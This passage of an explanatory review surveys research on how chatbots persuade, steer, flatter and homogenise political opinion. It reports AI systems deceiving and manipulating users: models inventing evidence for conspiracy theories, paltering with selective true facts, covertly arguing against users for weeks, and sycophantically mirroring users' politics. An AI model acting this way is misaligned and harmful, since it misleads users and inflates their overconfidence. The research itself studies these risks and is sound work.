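Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those in which the chatbot urged people to act, such as by signing a petition, were more persuasive. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the user already seems convinced. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims, so a long list of unsourced assertions could have scored low. People are probably more persuaded when a chatbot tells them more, but telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

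#### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* study, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. Models were less accurate when they tried to provide more information. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

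The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model producing more claims runs out of solid facts and starts using weak ones.

Users can't be relied on to notice false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Someone could therefore leave such a conversation with more false beliefs and a higher opinion of their own understanding, which would make them more overconfident.

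#### Arguing back

People may also resist a chatbot less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against everyone's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many of those surveyed beforehand thought an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

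That can't fully explain why the AI beat the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people which kind of partner they had. The researchers suggest instead that long, instant replies leave people less time to think of objections. Both explanations imply that a chatbot meant to correct overconfidence should write short messages and ask users for their objections.

### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

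Most people who ask a chatbot about a carbon price are using one that nobody has told to argue for or against it, but the chatbot may still lean towards a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models' answers to survey questions on American policy with those of 60,000 voters. Models that looked moderate overall often took strongly liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% to the right of the average strong Republican.

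The lean was much weaker in ordinary conversation. The researchers asked five newer models 883 political questions that people had put to ChatGPT. A panel of three AI judges rated between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model.

To test whether these leanings affect users, Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each subject, they chose some models that leaned left and others that leaned right. Participants either talked to one of these models for three minutes or gave their view without talking to anyone. The researchers told some models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

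The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on people's views, with an estimated shift of −0.2 percentage points towards the model's own position. When the same models were instructed to argue for a side, the shift was 10.6 points larger. Another group talked to a model instructed to present both sides, and their views were no different on average from those of people who had talked to nobody.

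This is encouraging, and the estimate for the uninstructed models is fairly precise. Its confidence interval runs from roughly −1.7 to +1.4 points, converted at the same rate as the study's other results. The researchers had decided in advance that shifts below about 4 points were too small to matter. But a shift of 1.4 points could decide a close vote if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone the same way. The conversations were also short, at three minutes, and some participants typed nothing. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, participants talked to largely uninstructed chatbots for about three times as long, and their average positions moved.

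#### Research with a chatbot or a search engine

A search engine is the natural comparison for a chatbot used to look something up. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election.

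In a trial, 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after, everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects, so the two they had not researched served as a comparison. Research made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

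Researching these subjects also moved people's political views. They agreed more with progressive statements about them and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. No one had told the chatbots or the search engines to persuade anyone. The facts on these subjects may tend to support progressive views, the sources people found may lean that way, or both. The chatbots steered people compared with doing no research, but not detectably more than search engines did.

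The trial doesn't prove that the two tools have the same effect. Luettgau and colleagues defined a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They found a difference of 0.02 in political views, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.16, past that limit in both directions. Doing any research had an effect of 0.23, so the difference between the tools could be more than half that size.

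In a follow-up with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user made no detectable difference to what people believed. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so any shifts it caused would have largely cancelled out in the averages the researchers compared. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion trials.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

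Paid participants in a survey experiment will usually discuss whatever the researchers choose. People using a chatbot at home mostly want help with something else. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment that measured what happens under those conditions. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It did not reveal that it was doing so.
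- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. On a 100-point scale where positions have a standard deviation of 25, they would be shifts of about 0.9 and 9 points.

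The smaller figure is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size and people's earlier attitudes explained 45% of the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be about 0.06 standard deviations either way. The true effect could then be between zero and about 0.1 standard deviations (2.5 points on the 100-point scale). Even the top of that range is less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

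Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. That seems right for a chatbot that has to wait for politics to come up. But a company that steered its users would probably push them all the same way, so even a 1-point shift could matter. People also ask chatbots about politics directly, particularly before elections, which would give a biased chatbot an opportunity to persuade them.

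Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects, and so far we don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning persuasive ability into real influence will be hard. These arguments count strongly against dramatic effects but only weakly against small ones, since nobody could trace a 1-point shift in an election result to chatbots.

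If a policy comes up too rarely in everyday use for a chatbot to change people's minds about it, it also comes up too rarely for the chatbot to correct their overconfidence. People would have to choose to have a long conversation about policy, and the risk of steering is much greater in such conversations.

### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

Telling users that a chatbot leans against their party makes it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Everyone discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. Beforehand, they saw one of four things:

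- no message
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party
- the same warning with facts about the political links of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a leading politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest warning. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the belief from 34% to 22%. The general warning made no detectable difference.

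The warning may have reduced the conversation's effect by more than 28%. The researchers had picked beliefs that people agreed with at least moderately, so some of the fall in agreement in every group was probably regression to the mean. If that accounted for 0.2 points, the conversation itself lowered agreement by 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with one, which means the warning reduced the effect by 34%.

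People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they don't seem to have simply dismissed the chatbot. This fits Tomaino's finding that people are easier to persuade when they argue back less, and it suggests that the warning worked partly by making people look for objections.

This warning has a drawback as a protection against steering, because the chatbot in this trial was meant to correct mistakes and the warning made people keep more of them. A warning would presumably also make people more resistant to a chatbot that was misleading them, but it doesn't help them distinguish that chatbot from one that is correcting them. Both parties' supporters reacted to the warning, so politicians who call a chatbot biased, rightly or wrongly, could make it less useful for correcting overconfidence among the people who trust those politicians most.

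### Telling a chatbot to be accurate

A developer could instead forbid the chatbot to say anything false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such a rule in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions. It raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against.

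The researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. This was partly because it failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, it was still only 64% as effective at promoting the theory as it was without the instruction.

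In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theories, and 41% to 89% of the claims they made while doing so were false. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory without being told to, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose conversations were supposed to raise it.

But the instruction to be accurate didn't stop the chatbot from misleading people. When a chatbot with this instruction promoted a theory, belief rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. A chatbot can mention only the suggestive facts, leave out the context or put two true statements side by side so that they imply a false one. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and point out that fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time won't catch it.

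Accuracy would probably do less to prevent steering on a carbon price than on the conspiracy theories. Nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so a chatbot limited to the truth could say little in their favor. But it could argue for or against a carbon price using only true claims, such as that it gives companies a reason to pollute less or that it raises fuel bills.

### Facts that correct and facts that persuade

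A chatbot that corrects overconfidence by presenting evidence works in much the same way as one that persuades. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial, a single conversation both corrected overconfidence and persuaded. A voter who learned why economists think rent control reduces the supply of housing lost a mistaken belief and, with it, a reason to support rent control.

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that offers relevant facts honestly is not manipulating people by this definition, but it can still steer them through the choice of facts.

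A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 true claims about a carbon price, each moves people by 0.3 points, as in the *Science* study, and each claim for the price cancels one against it.

| Claims in favour | Claims against | Expected net shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 13 | 7 | +1.8 points |
| 14 | 6 | +2.4 points |
| 20 | 0 | +6.0 points |

If a shift within ±2 points counts as too small to matter, a split of 13 to 7 would pass and one of 14 to 6 would fail, though few users would notice the difference. These assumptions are crude, since some facts matter far more than others and the 0.3 figure comes from conversations in which the chatbot argued only one side. Still, the result for Aldahoul and colleagues' balanced chatbot is at least consistent with the idea that opposing claims cancel out.

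Giving equal numbers of facts on each side can also mislead. If the evidence on whether a carbon price lowers emissions points mostly one way, a chatbot that gives five facts on each side will make the matter seem more uncertain than it is. It would keep the net shift in users' positions near zero but make their certainty less accurate. A designer who follows the evidence accepts that average positions may move, and then has to show that the facts were selected fairly.

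Designers could make steering easier to check for by limiting how much the chatbot says. Holding the AI to human speed and length reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. A chatbot that gave six facts, published in advance and reviewed by supporters and opponents of the policy, would have less power to steer users than one that produced 37 claims of its own choosing. It could also ask users how sure they were of each fact before revealing it, which would show them where they had been overconfident. Researchers have not tested whether six facts would be enough to improve people's calibration.

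## Whether wide use makes opinions more alike or more entrenched

Millions of people now ask the same few chatbots questions, and researchers disagree about how this will affect public opinion. Some predict that people will come to think alike because they hear similar answers, while others predict that chatbots will repeat users' own views back to them, making them more extreme and more certain. Either could happen without changing the average opinion, so a trial that checked only for steering would miss it.

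### What could become more alike

Homogenisation is a loss of variety in people's positions, the arguments they use or the mistakes they make. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models give millions of users the same suggestions, so those users come to draw on the same ideas, often without noticing.

If everyone moves 10% of the way towards a chatbot's position *m*, a person at *x* ends up at 0.9*x* + 0.1*m*. The second term is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the spread. The standard deviation falls by 10%, and the variance, which is its square, falls by 19% (0.9² = 0.81). The average also moves 10% of the way to *m*, so this kind of convergence is steering too, unless *m* is already the public's average. If people only become less certain, the spread of positions doesn't have to change.

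Whether competition between chatbots protects variety of opinion depends on where the chatbots stand and who uses them. In the table, positions on a carbon price follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and everyone moves 10% of the way towards their own chatbot's position. The last column compares people who started above 50 with people who started below it.

| Chatbots' positions | Who uses which | Standard deviation | Gap between the two sides' averages |
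|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | 25.0 | 39.9 |
| 60 | Everyone uses the same one | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| 40 and 60 | People pick at random | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| 40 and 60 | Each side picks the closer one | 23.3 | 37.9 |
| 20 and 80 | Each side picks the closer one | 25.0 | 41.9 |

Two moderate chatbots reduce the variety of opinions almost as much as one does, even if each side uses its own. The sides' opinions move apart only in the last row, where the chatbots are more extreme than their typical users.

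When many people rely on the same chatbot, they share its mistakes, which can make the majority less accurate even if the chatbot is more accurate than each of them. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a carbon price cut emissions in a neighbouring country. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Real voters already share many mistakes because they follow the same parties and newspapers, so the loss would be smaller. But people may also become more confident when they see others agree, without realising that they all asked the same chatbot.

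### The *Financial Times* analysis

The best-known case that chatbots make opinions more alike comes from the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who argued in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 that they may have the opposite effect to social media. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his evidence came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. He found that all the chatbots drew users away from the most extreme positions, with Grok drawing them towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

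James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that language models, not people, played the users who discussed politics with the chatbots. Half of these simulated users had opinions taken from the survey data. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's final position as a weighted average of the user's first position (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

This formula produces much of the convergence by itself. If a chatbot gave every user the same reply, the standard deviation would fall by exactly 20%, whatever the reply was. Rosen-Birch also objects that the 20% has no basis in the study Burn-Murdoch cites for it, which tested chatbots instructed to persuade. When Aldahoul and colleagues let models behave naturally, they detected no movement towards the model's position. The analysis is therefore better evidence of the positions chatbots take in their replies than of what their users will come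 to believe.

#### Whose centre?

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the personal blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that the centre is not neutral, a point Fisher and colleagues also make in arguing against neutral AI. It adds that Burn-Murdoch equates "moderate" with "expert-aligned", although journalists who sought the middle ground on climate change gave a misleading picture of what experts thought. It also disputes the chart's scale, saying that the survey questions were chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, so the far-left end was roughly where Barack Obama stood. Some fringe opinions will also turn out to be right, and a chatbot that draws people away from all of them will delay acceptance of the correct ones.

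The last point is the most relevant to overconfidence. Drawing people towards expert opinion on a factual question will usually make them more accurate, but if the question is about values, drawing them towards the middle only makes them more alike.

The political middle also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's 2026 election. The models mostly landed near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party, though Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. An American who considers Swedish politics left-wing might not consider those middle positions neutral.

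Chatbots may also share a preference for whatever policy is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that, in a test, six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time but backed the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when it was presented as new. If this applies to carbon prices, chatbots will draw people towards keeping them in countries that have them and towards rejecting them elsewhere. Opinions would then become more alike within each country but differ more between countries.

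### Arguments that sound alike

People can keep their positions but argue for them in less varied ways. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote either without help or with an AI assistant that made positive or critical suggestions. Those with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics, and the topics depended on which assistant they had. Some of that narrowness is due to the experiment's design, because the researchers gave both assistants a slant.

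In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. An ordinary assistant (Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek) then wrote another version of each paragraph from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions.

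With AI help, writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also came across as more alike, as the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5. This was partly because AI help added 18.3 points of perceived confidence for writers whose own writing was near the bottom of the confidence range, but only 2.6 points for those near the top.

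This result partly fits both predictions, because the opinions people expressed became both more uniform and more extreme. It doesn't show that the writers' own views changed. But a politician who receives a thousand letters about a carbon price, many of them written this way, would think voters are more certain than they are. Other voters would think so too, and might then see less reason to doubt their own views.

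#### A chatbot that adds missing arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tried to use a chatbot to increase the variety of arguments people discuss. They asked 66 experts from politics, universities and campaign groups about the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the discussion with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", with a short explanation.

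In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot averaged 15.4, and groups with it averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it. The effect was most reliable when the bot appeared as a moderator, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference.

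The bot posted three arguments, and the groups mentioned one or two more arguments than they otherwise would have, so people may simply have been replying to it. Such replies would still widen a discussion, but the bot did not make people feel better represented. In the second experiment, most groups with the bot rated the discussion as less representative of different views. Vuk and colleagues also chose a subject on which many people are still open to unfamiliar arguments, which is less true of immigration or abortion.

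A bot of this kind could widen each discussion while making different discussions more alike, because all the groups receive arguments from one list. A chatbot that gives everyone the same six facts about a carbon price, all approved by both sides, could have the same effect. If millions of people use the chatbot, those six facts may crowd out the rest of the debate. Designers could reduce this risk by having the chatbot draw facts at random, as the bot does, from a long list that both sides have approved.

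A chatbot's influence on a group may also depend on how similar the members are. In the simulation reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), groups of similar people and groups of varied people responded differently to a language model. The researchers infer that a model has more influence where people hear a narrower range of views from one another, but they call this speculative because they did not vary the range of views separately from the structure of the group.

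### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Chatbots adapt to their users, whereas the convergence prediction assumes that they tell everyone roughly the same thing. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil asked 21 models about controversial subjects, describing the user as left-wing, as right-wing or not at all in political terms. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models shifted towards the user's side. When the user's politics weren't described, 20 models fell to the left of the midpoint and Grok 4.1 fell to the right. The models adapted more on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic institutions. Their answers weren't factually wrong, but they left out facts and opinions that the user might not like.

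*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models played users with various political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots still moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and agreed most with users who had extreme views. They also recommended different news sources to different users. They expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts, which would directly damage users' calibration.

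These audits don't necessarily contradict Burn-Murdoch. A chatbot might give answers at 40 to a user at 20, and answers at 60 to a user at 80. It would be adapting to both users, but its answers would be milder than either user's views, as in the fourth row of the table. Neither audit measured effects on human users.

#### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o, which either validated their view, challenged it, discussed it without special instructions or talked about cats and dogs. The second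 used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that offered facts from those that only validated or disagreed.

Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones lowered both. This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot can lower certainty about contested policies, but it gives little support to the separability view, because positions also became less extreme. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, which Moore and Healy call overplacement.

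People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so asking each side whether a chatbot was fair may be misleading. Supporters and opponents of a carbon price could both rate a chatbot as fair because it flattered them. Stray's approval test avoids this problem only if both sides judge the same answer, so testers would have to show each side what the chatbot tells the other.

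A similar pattern appears in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those whose chatbot did not simply affirm them, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They were also less willing to make amends. The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's conviction and how much from the other chatbot lowering it.

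#### How selected examples create certainty

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot's agreement can make even a perfectly logical person overconfident. Suppose someone is 60% sure that carbon prices cut emissions and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot agrees and describes a country where emissions fell after it introduced a carbon price. The user reasons that such an example is twice as likely to turn up if the policy works, so the odds double from 1.5:1 to 3:1. After three such examples, the odds are 12:1, and the user is 92% sure.

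But if the chatbot picks examples to fit what the user already believes, it would have found three whether or not the policy works. The examples are therefore not evidence, and the user should still be 60% sure. If people with this much knowledge are right 60% of the time, becoming 92% sure worsens their expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.34. Someone who began 60% sure of the opposite view would get opposite examples and become 92% sure of that view. The average belief would not change, so a researcher who measured only the average would not notice that both people had become badly overconfident.

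Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, people stated a guess, said how sure they were and got another example from a chatbot. When the examples were random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of people found it. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as with chatbots built to confirm their guesses. The puzzle has nothing to do with politics, but it shows that a chatbot can inflate people's certainty without flattering them, by choosing examples that fit their guesses.

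### An ordinary chatbot compared with none

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots instructed the chatbots to agree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instead tested a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after talking with the chatbot for about three minutes.

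The ordinary chatbot was mildly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning. It still narrowed the gap in opinion between users who had leaned opposite ways by about a fifth, from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.81. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. A second version, instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning, raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap roughly unchanged.

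This is probably because 38% of what the ordinary chatbot said still went against the way people leaned, and they had probably not thought of those points. On questions with a right answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

People also became more certain, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a right answer and 0.12 on the others. Some of that added certainty was justified, since they had also become more accurate. But the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that ordinary chatbots will reduce overconfidence as a side effect, because people's choices converged while their certainty rose.

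Few of the 30 decisions resembled a partisan dispute. People had leaned one way for only about a minute, whereas a voter may have opposed gun control for thirty years. Conlon and Schwardmann note that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, which covered four of the most polarised subjects in American politics.

### Whether people would choose to be unsettled

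A chatbot that makes people doubt themselves has to compete for users with chatbots that don't. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently preferred and chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the opposite. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. However, they compared strong with mild sycophancy, while the other studies compared agreement with disagreement or a lack of affirmation. People may like a moderate amount of agreement, close to what companies already provide. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, the average model was about as sycophantic as their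 ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time. Market pressure may therefore not make chatbots more and more flattering, but it gives companies little reason to offer one that unsettles people.

Users' stated wishes are a poor predictor of what they will accept. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In a further study, warning writers about this distortion made no reliable difference.

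A designer could still make doubt easier to accept by building a chatbot that is warm towards its users but gives them the facts against their view. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A warm chatbot may be easier to sell than one that argues, though users who want to be told they are right will notice that it doesn't simply agree with them.

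*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing users several personas with different outlooks side by side, instead of a single finished answer. This could preserve some variety in arguments. It would do less to reduce shared errors, because the personas would typically run on the same model and could all repeat its mistakes.

#### What developers' rules require

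Developers publish documents, often called constitutions or model specs, that set out how their chatbots should behave. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. OpenAI also tells the model not to be sycophantic. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones.

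A chatbot that followed these rules would avoid much of what the audits found. But the rules concern what a chatbot writes, and fair answers can still make users' opinions more alike. If a chatbot gave every user the same balanced summary of the carbon price debate, each answer could satisfy the rules while millions of people came away with the same four arguments. To detect that, a developer would have to measure the spread of users' opinions and the variety of their arguments, as well as the balance of each reply.

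### When to expect each outcome

The evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots make opinions more alike on questions where people have no settled view. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best test of this, because it used real people, a realistic chatbot and a comparison group. Chatbots are more likely to entrench opinions when they can detect which side a user is on and select facts to match. The audits suggest that this happens most with people whose views are already extreme.

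Wide use could make some opinions more alike and others more entrenched in the same population. Suppose 100 people rate their support for a carbon price on a scale from 0 to 100. Eighty hold mild views, half at 40 and half at 60, and after using chatbots they move to 42 and 58. The other 20 hold strong views, half at 10 and half at 90, and they move to 7 and 93. The 80 with mild views have moved closer together, but the standard deviation for all 100 has risen from 20.0 to 20.5. This pattern might explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence while the spread of opinion rose slightly in DeliberationBench, though nobody has tested it.

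In either case, everyday use probably has little effect on opinions about any one policy. Even a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely moved opinions in Kalla's field experiment, and most chatbots aren't designed to persuade. People's arguments may become more alike sooner than their positions do, because people can quickly adopt a chatbot's wording without changing their minds.

Certainty rose both in the experiment where people converged and in those where they became more extreme. A chatbot meant to reduce overconfidence would therefore have to counteract the tendency of ordinary chatbots to make people more certain. It would need to be especially careful with examples, looking for cases that could prove the user wrong as readily as for cases that fit the user's view.
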